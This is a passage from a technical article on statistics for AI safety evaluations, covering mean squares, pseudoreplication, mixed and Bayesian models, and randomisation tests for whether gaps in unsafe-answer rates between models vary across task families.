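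To estimate them, the evaluator calculates three mean squares from averages at different levels:

- MS(run) = Σ(yᵢⱼₖᵣ − ȳᵢⱼₖ)² / (mfK(R − 1))
- MS(prompt) = R Σ(ȳᵢⱼₖ − ȳᵢⱼ − ȳⱼₖ + ȳⱼ)² / ((m − 1)f(K − 1))
- MS(family) = KR Σ(ȳᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ − ȳⱼ + ȳ)² / ((m − 1)(f − 1))

A bar means an average over every subscript that is missing. Each sum runs over the subscripts that appear in it.

MS(run) measures variation between runs of the same prompt by the same model, so its expected value is σ²(run). The other two expected values follow from the result for single-score tables, where the expected residual mean square is the noise variance plus the interaction variance. Averaging the R runs of each prompt in one family gives a models-by-prompts table with one number per cell. In this table, the noise variance is σ²(run)/R and the interaction variance is σ²(model×prompt), so the expected residual mean square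 is σ²(run)/R + σ²(model×prompt). Multiplying this by R gives the expected value of MS(prompt).

Averaging over the prompts as well gives the usual models-by-families table. Each cell's noise variance is σ²(model×prompt)/K + σ²(run)/(KR). Adding σ²(interaction) and multiplying by KR gives the expected value of MS(family).

| Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|
| MS(run) | σ²(run) |
| MS(prompt) | σ²(run) + Rσ²(model×prompt) |
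| MS(family) | σ²(run) + Rσ²(model×prompt) + KRσ²(interaction) |

MS(family) and MS(prompt) differ only by the last term, so the estimate of the interaction variance is

(MS(family) − MS(prompt)) / KR.

In the same way, (MS(prompt) − MS(run))/R estimates the model-by-prompt variance. The University of New Hampshire's *Rules for determining Expected Mean Squares (EMS)* gives a mechanical procedure for larger designs. It also explains that a test for a component divides one mean square by another whose expected value lacks only that component. The test for the interaction therefore divides MS(family) by MS(prompt).

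These formulas require a balanced design, in which every family has the same number of prompts and every prompt has the same number of runs. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), where models from seven providers score every text, the mean-square estimates match those from restricted maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting mixed models. When some families have many more prompts than others, the two methods can give different estimates, and analysts usually fit a mixed model.

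### A false alarm from the wrong denominator

Suppose a test covers four models and five families, with ten prompts per family and five runs per prompt, for 1,000 answers in all. The model-by-prompt variation has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 30. (A model that answers a prompt unsafely 10% of the time has this much run-to-run noise, because √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3.) Suppose also that there is no interaction, so the gap between any two models is the same in every family when averaged over all the family's possible prompts, not just the ten tested.

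| | Degrees of freedom | Expected value, no interaction | Expected value, interaction of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS(run) | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| MS(prompt) | 135 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| MS(family) | 12 | 2,900 | 7,900 |

An evaluator who divides MS(family) by MS(run) will typically get an F ratio of about 2,900/900 = 3.2. The 5% threshold with 12 and 800 degrees of freedom is 1.76, and the p-value for 3.2 is about 0.0001. With normally distributed effects, this test would report a significant interaction in about 88% of such evaluations, although none exists. Subtracting MS(run) would also give a false estimate of the interaction's variance, (2,900 − 900)/50 = 40 squared points, which is a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Dividing by MS(prompt) instead gives a ratio close to 1.

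The false alarm comes from the choice of prompts. If model B happens to be weak on three of the ten malware prompts, its unsafe rate in that cell goes up, and the weakness recurs in all five runs. The evaluator has 50 answers but only ten independent pieces of evidence about how B handles malware requests. Adding runs makes the mistake worse. With 20 runs per prompt, the wrong ratio would be about 9.9.

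*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) uses the term pseudoreplication for this kind of error, in which researchers test an effect against an error term that doesn't fit the hypothesis. Of 176 experimental studies in ecology, 27% made this error, as did 48% of those that used inferential statistics. Software can make the mistake easy. According to SAS's *Error Terms in F Tests*, the usual fixed-effects analysis divides every mean square by the same error term, but nested random effects need each level compared with the next one down.

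In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named the same error in the study of language "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Ball and colleagues recount the thought experiment by Edmund Coleman that Clark used. One researcher thinks people do better at some task with nouns than with verbs, another thinks the opposite, and there is actually no difference. Each picks a random set of nouns and verbs and tests many people on them. Both can get significant results in their own favour, and both results can replicate with new participants as long as the words stay the same. In a safety evaluation, prompts correspond to the words and runs to the participants.

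Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated the standard tests of the time, which allow for chance variation among participants or among words but not both. In extreme cases, false alarms were at least ten times as frequent as intended. The problem also affects brain imaging. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* re-analyses imaging data with the stimuli treated as a random sample, and standardised effects often fall by half or more. Over 60% of the 100 published articles it surveyed clearly needed that kind of analysis.

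With only two models and two families, an analyst can avoid the wrong denominator by running an ordinary t-test on per-prompt differences. Each difference is one model's average over its runs on a prompt minus the other model's average on the same prompt. The test compares the ten differences in one family with the ten in the other. It estimates noise from the spread across prompts, so extra runs can't inflate the sample size.

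### Ten prompts run five times, or fifty prompts run once

Each cell in the example uses 50 calls to a model. The difference between two safety gaps involves four cells, so its variance is

4 × (σ²(model×prompt)/K + σ²(run)/(KR)).

With ten prompts run five times each, the variance is 4 × (400/10 + 900/50) = 232 squared points, and the standard error is 15.2 points. With fifty prompts run once each, the variance is 4 × (400/50 + 900/50) = 104 squared points, and the standard error is 10.2 points.

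| Prompts × runs per cell | Standard error for the family | Standard error for these exact prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 50 | 40.9 | 8.5 |
| 5 × 10 | 19.8 | 8.5 |
| 10 × 5 | 15.2 | 8.5 |
| 25 × 2 | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| 50 × 1 | 10.2 | 8.5 |

The last column leaves out the model-by-prompt variation, which is correct if the evaluator only cares about the prompts in the test. For a claim about the whole family, 8.5 points understates the standard error in every row. Even if the ten prompts were run an unlimited number of times, the standard error for the family would be 12.6 points, which is larger than with fifty prompts run once.

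Running fifty prompts once, rather than ten prompts five times, also makes a real interaction easier to detect. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 5 points, the correct F test would find it about 55% of the time with fifty prompts and about 24% of the time with ten. Either way, a 1,000-answer evaluation can easily miss an interaction that could matter a lot to somebody choosing a model.

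*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic. For a fixed total number of responses, the statistic's variance grows with the number of responses per prompt, so one per prompt is best. The derivation assumes that new prompts take no effort to produce, but safety prompts often do. For example, someone has to write a malware request that is realistic, unambiguous and absent from the training data, and then check it.

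When a new prompt costs as much as c answers and m models share it, the best number of runs per prompt is

√(σ²(run)/σ²(model×prompt) × c/m).

For the four models in the example, this comes to five runs when a prompt costs about as much as 44 answers. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) does a similar calculation for a single model's accuracy on programming problems, where run-to-run noise was small compared with the differences between problems. There, repeated runs become worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 answers, and five runs are best when it costs about 88. Missing the best number of runs has a fairly small effect. If a problem costs a tenth as much, using five runs makes the interval only 9% wider than the best number would.

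Running each prompt only once also leaves no MS(run). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, warns that with one trial per model and item, the model-by-item interaction can't be separated from run-to-run noise. This isn't a problem for a claim about families, because the expected value of MS(prompt) is then σ²(run) + σ²(model×prompt), which is exactly the noise to compare with MS(family).

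The evaluator does need repeated runs to draw conclusions about particular prompts, because a model that gave an unsafe answer to a prompt once might do so every time or one time in twenty. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes the same argument about wording, whose effect can look larger than it is when a single answer is treated as typical of its prompt. The evaluator also needs repeated runs for planning, because the best number of runs depends on the ratio of the two variances.

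A sensible compromise is to run most prompts once and a random subset several times. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats, including plans that repeat only some tasks. The method uses disagreement between runs of the same task to bound the error, so the confidence intervals are narrower when the repeats mostly agree.

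### Whether the families are a sample

So far the prompts have been a random sample and the families have been fixed, which means the evaluator doesn't want to generalise from a family such as malware to any others. With fixed families, σ²(interaction) is shorthand for Σγᵢⱼ²/((m − 1)(f − 1)). If the families are a sample from a larger set, σ²(interaction) is the variance of the interaction in that set. The F test for the interaction is the same in both cases.

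Whether the families are treated as fixed or as a sample does affect claims about the models' average safety. In the example with ten prompts and five runs, the standard error of the average gap between two models over the five families is 4.8 points if the families are fixed. If they are a sample and the interaction has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error rises to 7.9, because a different five families might have favoured the other model. Anyone who reads a composite score as a measure of safety in general is treating the families as a sample, even if the published standard error was calculated for fixed families.

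Treating families as fixed effects seems the better default when asking whether gaps vary. Nobody draws safety families at random from all possible harms, and five families give little information about the spread in a larger set. Random effects make more sense as the table grows. *DEPART* (2026) compares seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages. It treats the two-way interactions as random because estimating hundreds of them separately would overfit the data. It leaves out the three-way interaction because each combination has only one observation.

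### Logistic mixed models for yes-or-no scores

Mean squares treat run-to-run noise as equal in every cell, but the noise in a yes-or-no score depends on the unsafe rate. A logistic mixed model avoids this by moving the whole sum to the log-odds scale. If p is the probability that model i answers prompt k unsafely, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + πₖ₍ⱼ₎ + δᵢₖ₍ⱼ₎.

The statistical model has no separate term for run-to-run noise because p determines it. It is called "mixed" because it estimates some effects individually, such as AI-model effects, and treats others, such as prompt effects, as draws from a normal distribution whose variance it estimates. Here γ measures the interaction in log-odds.

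A mixed model does not by itself prevent pseudoreplication. A common specification gives each prompt only a random intercept, which represents its average difficulty. That captures π but omits δ, so the false alarm from the 1,000-answer example recurs when there are several runs per prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) prints code for this kind of specification and notes that effects that vary by item may also need a random slope. In a safety evaluation, that slope is the model-by-prompt term. With only one run per prompt, the evaluator can leave δ out, because a single yes or no can't show extra spread.

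Variance components in log-odds are not comparable with those in percentage points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a model of this type, including a benchmark-by-model term, to 29,923 results from 54 AI models. When a calculation needs the noise in a single answer, the paper uses a conventional value instead of a measured one: π²/3, or about 3.29, the variance of the standard logistic distribution. The percentage of log-odds variance attributed to the interaction therefore depends partly on this convention.

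Keller and colleagues tested logistic mixed models on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). They compared three ways to calculate a confidence interval for a model's accuracy. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the resulting intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, they are valid but wider than necessary. Running each question several times narrows them, and the mixed model narrows them further.

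To achieve that last gain, the mixed model has to assume a distribution for question difficulty. In the simulations it gave correct estimates when the assumptions held. The published comparison also covers one AI model's accuracy at a time, so an evaluator would have to add the interaction and the model-by-prompt term to find out whether a gap varies.

An example from NIST illustrates the choice between adding prompts and adding runs. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about tables of data and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent from run to run, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic problems, the questions varied less in difficulty and the models were less consistent. Extra runs would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic task,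 and extra questions would improve it more for the table task, but a single-score table would show about 83% for both.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version of these models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data to give a range of plausible values, called a credible interval. HiBayES also pools information across levels, so the estimate for a benchmark with few questions draws on data from the other benchmarks and moves towards their average. The method is intended especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points per group, which are common when a single agent task costs hundreds of dollars.

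One of its demonstrations is a small models-by-families table. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o each answered questions from two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, which had between 257 and 3,498 questions each. On the coding benchmark DS-1000, the 95% intervals for accuracy were 34–40% for Claude and 47–53% for GPT-4o. On the reading benchmark BoolQ, they were 75–78% for Claude and 80–83% for GPT-4o.

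GPT-4o's lead was therefore about 13 points on DS-1000 and 5 on BoolQ. If we calculate standard errors from the reported intervals and treat the four estimates as independent, the leads differ by about 3.3 standard errors. In log-odds, the leads are 0.53 and 0.30, and they differ by only about two standard errors. Luettgau and colleagues report the intervals for each benchmark but don't compare the leads, which would show whether the gap varies.

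Their statistical model doesn't estimate the interaction separately either. It gives each AI model its own coding and reasoning effects, drawn around that model's average, but has no term for how hard coding is for both AI models. The variance between domains therefore mixes the shared difficulty of a family with the interaction. The statistical model also works from the total number of correct answers per benchmark, so it doesn't use the fact that both AI models answered the same questions. An evaluator can fix both problems within the same framework by adding shared family and prompt effects.

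The paper argues that its intervals are wider than conventional standard errors and so protect against overconfidence. This comparison is misleading because an interval of one standard error on either side of an estimate has about 68% coverage, while the credible intervals have 95%. For Claude on DS-1000, the ordinary 95% binomial interval is 34–40%, the same as the credible interval. With a thousand questions, the hierarchical model gives practically the same answer as the simple one, so its advantages must come from smaller or more complicated datasets.

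Another demonstration, closer to such a case, covers four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0% or 100%. A binomial model with one effect per task fitted these results much worse than a beta-binomial model, which lets each count have its own success probability. This accounts for much the same variation as a model-by-prompt term would, because some models always solve tasks that others never solve. Treating ten attempts at such a task as ten independent pieces of evidence would be pseudoreplication.

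Luettgau and colleagues also used this model to test whether more reasoning helps equally on easy, medium and hard tasks. For OpenAI's o1, the interval for the effect excluded zero on easy and medium tasks but included it on hard ones, and they conclude that reasoning was "not effective on hard tasks". The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because an interval that includes zero may also include the effect found on medium tasks. Calculating an interval for the difference between the two effects would check whether they differ.

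### Estimates of zero

The estimate (MS(family) − MS(prompt))/KR is negative whenever MS(family) is smaller than MS(prompt). A variance can't be negative, so analysts and most mixed-model software report zero instead. In the example with ten prompts and five runs, this happens about 55% of the time when there is no interaction and about 25% of the time when the interaction has a standard deviation of 5 points.

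An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence of a constant gap. If MS(family) and MS(prompt) were equal in that example, the estimate would be exactly zero, but a 95% confidence interval for the interaction's standard deviation would run from zero to about 10 points. With fifty prompts run once, the upper end would fall to about 7. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, a study in which people rated 18 pieces of music, the estimated variance between the pieces was exactly zero, and the paper sensibly concludes only that no further variance was detectable in its data.

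When a variance term is estimated as zero, some analysts delete it and refit the model. If the deleted term is the model-by-prompt variation, the new fit treats every run as independent evidence, so a chance estimate of zero can cause pseudoreplication. Keeping the term is safer whenever the design has several runs per prompt.

The lower bound of zero also complicates the usual significance test for mixed models, which compares the fit with and without the variance component. Because the component can't be negative, the improvement in fit is exactly zero about half the time when there is no interaction. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the correct reference distribution, an equal mixture of zero and a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This lowers the 5% threshold from the usual 3.84 to 2.71, so an analyst who uses 3.84 will miss more real interactions than necessary.

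### Shrinking extreme cells

Even when an interaction is real, the most extreme cell in a table is probably exaggerated. With twenty cells, the largest residual is likely to belong to a cell where a true difference and a lucky or unlucky choice of prompts pointed the same way. Random-effects models correct for this by shrinkage. They multiply each cell's observed interaction by

σ²(interaction) / (σ²(interaction) + noise variance of the cell).

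With ten prompts run five times each, the noise variance of a cell is 400/10 + 900/50 = 58 squared points. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 10 points, the shrinkage factor is 100/(100 + 58), or 0.63, and an observed interaction of 20 points shrinks to 12.7. With fifty prompts run once each, the noise variance is 26 and the same 20 points shrink to 15.9. If the estimated interaction variance is zero, every cell's interaction shrinks to zero and the statistical model predicts the same gap in every family.

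Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average over the table, but it can make the estimate worse for a single cell that really is different. Suppose nineteen cells are unremarkable and one model has a serious weakness on fraud requests, perhaps because its developer left them out of the safety training. Such an outlier is implausible under the normal distribution used in the formula, so the method pulls it towards the others. Missing a dangerous cell is usually worse than investigating a harmless one, so evaluators should also publish the unshrunk rates and run more prompts in any cell that stands out.

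In a Bayesian model, the prior also affects how far the cells shrink. HiBayES gives the standard deviation between domains a prior that puts about 95% of its weight below 0.2 log-odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a difference of 1.8 log-odds. With thousands of questions, the data easily outweigh the prior, but with ten or twenty they might not, and the estimates could look alike mainly because of the prior.

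### Intervals and equivalence margins

An interval for the difference between two gaps is more useful than a test of whether the interaction is exactly zero, because the interval shows which sizes are still plausible. The gap between two models with different training will almost never be the same in every family, so a large enough evaluation will almost always reject zero, and a small one will often fail to. An interval from 1 to 3 points and one from 1 to 39 points both exclude zero, but only the second includes differences large enough to matter to most users.

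To show that a gap is practically constant, the evaluator has to choose an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference that would not affect the decision. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the gap is constant for that purpose. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly holds that, in model selection, a statistically significant term is not worth including if it doesn't change the reliability or the ranking.

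HiBayES instead counts two models as equivalent when one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. Small samples make this more likely because they produce wide intervals. If one model gives 4 unsafe answers in 20, its interval is roughly 7% to 40%. If another gives 300 in 1,000, its interval is about 27% to 33%, which fits inside the first. The rule would call the models equivalent, although the data are quite compatible with a true gap of 20 points.

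Showing that two gaps are equivalent takes far more data than most evaluations collect. With 50 prompts per cell, each run once, the 95% interval for the difference between the gaps extends 20 points on either side of the estimate. To fit the interval within a 5-point margin, an evaluator would need about 800 prompts in each of the four cells, even if the estimated difference were zero.

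## What random assignment of prompts and seeds makes possible

Mean squares and mixed models rely on assumptions about how scores vary, such as independent errors or normally distributed prompt effects. An evaluator who randomly assigns prompts to models, for example, can instead calculate p-values from that assignment alone. This works well for testing whether one model is safer than another, but testing whether the gap varies across task families is harder because the average gap is unknown.

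### A randomisation test by hand

Suppose an evaluator has six malware requests and wants to know whether a safety instruction changes a model's answers. The evaluator adds the instruction to three requests chosen at random, then runs each of the six requests ten times with seeds fixed in advance. A seed is a number that starts the model's random choice of words.

| | Unsafe answers out of ten | Mean |
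|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 1, 3, 6 | 3.33 |
| Without the instruction | 5, 8, 9 | 7.33 |

Each request has two potential outcomes, the count it would get with the instruction and the count it would get without, and the evaluator sees only one of them. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, treat both as fixed constants, so only the assignment is random. The evaluator knows the probability of each assignment, because all 20 ways to choose three requests out of six were equally likely.

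The evaluator fills in the missing outcomes by assuming a null hypothesis, usually that the instruction makes no difference to any request. Under that hypothesis, the request with nine unsafe answers would have had nine with the instruction too. The evaluator can then work out the difference in means that each of the 20 assignments would have produced.

| Size of the difference in means | Number of assignments |
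|---|---|
| 4.67 | 2 |
| 4.00 | 2 |
| 2.67 | 4 |
| 2.00 | 2 |
| 1.33 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 |

The observed difference is 4. Four of the 20 possible assignments give a difference at least that large in either direction, so the two-sided p-value is 4/20 = 0.20. This is a randomisation test, which compares the observed result with the results of all the other possible assignments. It needs no assumption about the distribution of the scores.

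Even if every request with the instruction had a lower count than every request without it, that assignment and its mirror image would make up 2 of the 20 possible assignments. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 0.10, so an experiment with three requests in each group cannot reach significance at the 5% level. With four requests in each group, there are 70 assignments and the minimum is 0.03. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, recount the statistician Ronald Fisher's original 1935 example, which was also this size. A colleague said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first, and Fisher gave her eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. Someone guessing would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70.

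### Sharp and weak null hypotheses

A sharp null hypothesis, such as "the instruction changes nothing for any request", determines every missing outcome. A weak null hypothesis restricts only some summary of the effects, usually their average. If the instruction prevents five unsafe answers on each of three requests and causes five on each of the other three, the weak null of no average effect is true but the sharp null is false.

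Users usually care about the average. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced potential outcomes in 1923, argued in 1935 that a farmer cares about the yield of the whole field, not about small differences in how two varieties of a crop react to local variations in the soil. Caughey and colleagues quote Neyman dismissing the sharp null as "uninteresting and academic", and they report a similar criticism from the statistician Andrew Gelman.

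But they also show that many one-sided tests support stronger conclusions than these critics accept. If such a test rejects "no effect on any request" in favour of fewer unsafe answers, it also rejects every hypothesis in which the instruction had either no effect or a harmful one on each request, however much the effects vary. The method can also put a lower limit on the number of units affected. In a re-analysis of chromosome damage in 20 people exposed to benzene and 20 who were not, Caughey and colleagues conclude with 90% confidence that exposure is harmful for at least 15 of the 40. An evaluator could similarly put a lower limit on the number of prompts for which a new safety measure makes the answers worse, if the measure was assigned at random.

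### Why one prompt per model is not enough

Agricultural researchers often divide a field into blocks of similar soil and give each treatment one randomly chosen plot in every block. In a safety evaluation, the task families are the blocks, the models are the treatments and the prompts are the plots. With two models, each family has two prompts, and a coin toss decides which model gets which prompt.

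Random assignment in this design allows a test of the average gap between the models. It doesn't allow a test of the interaction, as the statisticians M. B. Wilk (1955) and Sidney Addelman (1969) established. For example, suppose there are two models and the null hypothesis is that model B's unsafe rate is τ points higher than model A's on every prompt. If B gets the harder prompt in a family, the observed gap is τ plus the difference in difficulty. If A gets it, the gap is τ minus the same amount. The distance between the observed gap and τ is the same either way, so the sum of the squared distances over the families is the same for every assignment. A randomization test based on that sum therefore always gives a p-value of 1, however large the interaction is.

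Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014), in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*, show that the expected residual mean square over all possible assignments mixes interaction and noise, as in a single-score table. (Neyman omitted the interaction by mistake in 1935, and Fisher was the only discussant to identify the faulty equation.) In their numerical example, one treatment leads by 1.5 in the first block and trails by 1.5 in the second. The interaction contributes 2.25 of the expected residual mean square of 215.875, which is too little to detect in a single experiment.

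The remedy is to give each model at least two prompts in every family, again at random. Statisticians call this a generalised randomised block design. The invented example below shows unsafe rates in percent, with four prompts per family, each run 50 times on the model that received it.

| | Fraud | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50, 54 | 40, 44 |
| Model B | 56, 60 | 66, 70 |
| Gap between the means | 6 | 26 |

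Suppose for now that the average gap is known to be 16 points. The null hypothesis is then that B's rate is 16 points above A's on every prompt. The evaluator subtracts 16 from each of B's rates to get A's rate on the same prompt, and adds 16 to each of A's rates to get B's. There are six ways to split a family's four prompts evenly between the models, so the two families together have 6 × 6 = 36 possible assignments. The two families' observed gaps differ by 20 points, and only the actual assignment and its mirror image produce a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/36, or 0.056. With three prompts per model in each family, there would be 400 assignments, and the p-value could be as low as 0.005.

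The shuffling has to follow the design, so model labels are shuffled only among prompts in the same family. *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect* (2020) also warns against pooling the families when the share of units assigned to each treatment differs from family to family, and uses a weighted average of the separate estimates instead. Suppose two identical models respond unsafely to 3% of bias questions and 30% of malware requests. If 80% of model A's prompts are bias questions and 80% of model B's are malware requests, the pooled unsafe rates are 8.4% for A and 24.6% for B.

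### Giving every model the same prompt

An evaluator can send the same prompt to every model, whereas a plot of land can grow only one variety in a season. If the seeds are fixed and the software reproduces its answers exactly, the evaluator observes every potential outcome. The gap on those prompts with those seeds is then known exactly, and so is any difference between the gaps in two families. A statistical test is needed only for claims about other seeds or prompts.

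Sharing prompts also makes the estimated gap more precise, as explained earlier. Suppose prompt difficulty in the 1,000-answer example has a standard deviation of 30 points. With 50 prompts per model, each run once, the standard error of the gap in one family is 7.2 points if the models share the prompts and 9.4 if they don't.

Giving each model separate prompts makes sense mainly when the models can't share the same ones. Human testers who try to provoke unsafe answers are harder to share than prompts, because someone who has attacked one model brings that experience to the next. An evaluator can assign testers to models at random within each task family and analyse the results as a generalised randomised block design.

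Researchers can't randomly assign prompts to task families, because a prompt's content determines its family. Malware prompts may also be longer than bias questions or come from a different source, and randomly assigning models doesn't remove those differences. It can help show that the safety gap differs between two sets of prompts, but not that the subject matter is the reason. Shuffling prompts between families requires a separate assumption that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their family labels wouldn't change the joint distribution of the data.

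### What an evaluator can still randomise

| What the evaluator randomises | What this protects against |
|---|---|
| The draw of prompts from a larger pool | A selection that happens to suit one model, including an unconscious one |
| The subset of prompts each model gets, when the budget doesn't cover all of them | Easier prompts going to one model |
| The order of the runs and the server | Software updates or heavy traffic that affect some cells more than others |
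| The seeds | A seed that someone chose after seeing the results |
| The judge for each answer | A harsh judge scoring most of one model's answers |

If an evaluator runs all the fraud prompts on Monday and all the malware prompts on Tuesday, and one developer updates its model on Monday night, the update will look like an interaction between model and task family. Running the families and models in random order spreads the effect of the update across all the families.

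Randomisation can still produce a bad order. If three models each get two of six time slots, there are 90 possible orders, and in six of them every model has its two slots back to back. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed constrained randomisation for this kind of problem in 1956. The evaluator rules out the undesirable orders beforehand and draws at random from the rest. The randomisation test must then use only the orders that could have been drawn.

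Randomly assigning judges turns differences between them into noise, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. If every judge is too lenient towards long answers, a model that writes long answers will look safer than it is, however the evaluator assigns the judges. Similarly, a random sample of prompts supports claims only about the pool it was drawn from, which might come from a single website.

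### Sharing random numbers between models

Evaluators can also give several models the same random numbers. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler uses random numbers to pick one. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the models use the same random numbers at each step, so differences between their answers can't come from different random draws. Sharing the numbers doesn't change how likely each model is to give any particular answer.

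For scores R on the same prompts, the paper shows that

variance of the gap with separate random numbers = variance with shared ones + 2 × Cov(R_A, R_B),

where the covariance is the one under shared random numbers. Sharing therefore helps whenever the models tend to succeed and fail together.

Suppose model A answers "yes" to a harmful yes-or-no question 30% of the time and model B does so 40% of the time. If the models use separate random numbers, the variance of the difference is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.45. If they use the same random numbers, B answers "yes" whenever A does, and the two models differ in only 10% of runs. The variance is then 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09, so a fifth as many runs give the same precision.

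Sharing random numbers helps less predictably with longer answers, because once two answers diverge, the same numbers apply to different sentences. On three benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions about models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They expect the largest savings for similar models, such as two fine-tuned versions of one original. The method assumes that the models share a token vocabulary, and the evaluator must control the sampler. It therefore suits a developer comparing two versions of its own model much better than an outsider comparing products from rival companies.

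Shared random numbers do not reduce model-by-prompt variation. In the 1,000-answer example, the difference between two gaps had a standard error of 15.2 points with ten prompts run five times each. If sharing removed three quarters of the run-to-run variance from each gap, the standard error would fall only to 13.3 points. With fifty prompts run once each, the same reduction would lower it from 10.2 to 7.1 points.

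When people or models judge which of two answers is better, the ranking of three or more models can depend on whether their answers were generated with shared or separate random numbers, even with unlimited data. A model's average unsafe rate doesn't have this problem because it depends only on that model's own distribution of answers.

### The unknown average gap

The calculation for fraud and malware assumed an average gap of 16 points, but 16 was only an estimate, the average of 6 and 26. A test of "no gap" doesn't need an estimate, because a gap of zero determines all the missing outcomes. The hypothesis of "the same gap everywhere" doesn't specify the gap's size, so the missing outcomes remain unknown. Statisticians call the unknown size a nuisance parameter.

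The p-value can depend heavily on the assumed common gap. If that gap were 6 points instead of 16, the filled-in outcomes would change and 10 of the 36 assignments would produce a difference of at least 20 points between the gaps, so the p-value would be 0.28 instead of 0.056.

Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, compare two ways of dealing with this. The simpler is to plug in the estimated average effect and proceed as if it were the true one. Their preferred method has four steps:

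1. Calculate a confidence interval for the average effect with a very high level of confidence, such as 99.9%.
2. For each of many values in that interval, fill in the missing outcomes and run the randomisation test.
3. Take the largest of the resulting p-values.
4. Add the chance that the interval misses the true value, here 0.001.

Adding 0.001 to the largest p-value in the interval gives a valid p-value. If the interval contains the true average effect, the largest p-value is at least as large as the correct one, and the added 0.001 covers the 0.1% chance that the interval misses it. In the fraud and malware example, the 99.9% interval for the average gap runs from about −1 to 33 points (assuming normal scores with equal variance), and the largest p-value in it is 0.33. With only eight prompts, the data provide very little evidence about whether the gap varies.

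The penalty is usually smaller in larger experiments. Ding and colleagues simulated 200 units with a constant effect of 2 and skewed outcomes. The p-value was 0.16 using the true effect, 0.09 using the estimated effect, and 0.17 using the maximum. They also measured how often each method gives a false alarm at the 5% level.

| Distribution of outcomes | Units | Plug-in | Maximum over the interval |
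|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Exponential (skewed) | 100 | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Log-normal (very skewed) | 100 | 15.1% | 4.5% |
| Normal | 1,000 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| Exponential (skewed) | 1,000 | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| Log-normal (very skewed) | 1,000 | 7.0% | 5.0% |

Unsafe rates for individual prompts are often very skewed, with many zeros and a few high values, so the plug-in method looks risky for safety data.

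Plugging in the observed average gap fails completely in a design with one prompt per model in each family. Suppose the analyst tests six families, using the variance of the six gaps as the test statistic. Every gap stays the same distance from the plugged-in value under all 64 assignments, so the variance is largest when the gaps average to that value. The observed gaps always average to it because the analyst plugged in their average. The p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.03, for practically any data, whether or not there is an interaction. Taking the maximum p-value over all possible average gaps gives 1, in line with Wilk and Addelman's result.

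The maximum method reduces statistical power. In normally distributed data where the standard deviation of the effects was half that of the untreated outcomes, it detected the variation in effects 23% of the time with 100 units and 93% with 400. When the ratio was a fifth instead of half, it detected the variation only 52% of the time with 800 units.

Ding and colleagues' null hypothesis is also stricter than this subject needs, since it requires the same effect on every unit. The test could reject it because the gap varies from prompt to prompt, even if it doesn't vary from family to family. They offer a second version that lets the effect differ between groups and tests for remaining variation within each group. They applied it to 3,586 children in a trial of Head Start, an American preschool programme, and got a p-value of 0.003 after allowing the effect to vary by age, language background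 and earlier skills. For a safety table, that version would detect model-by-prompt variation within families, but it wouldn't test whether the families differ.

### Dividing by the standard error

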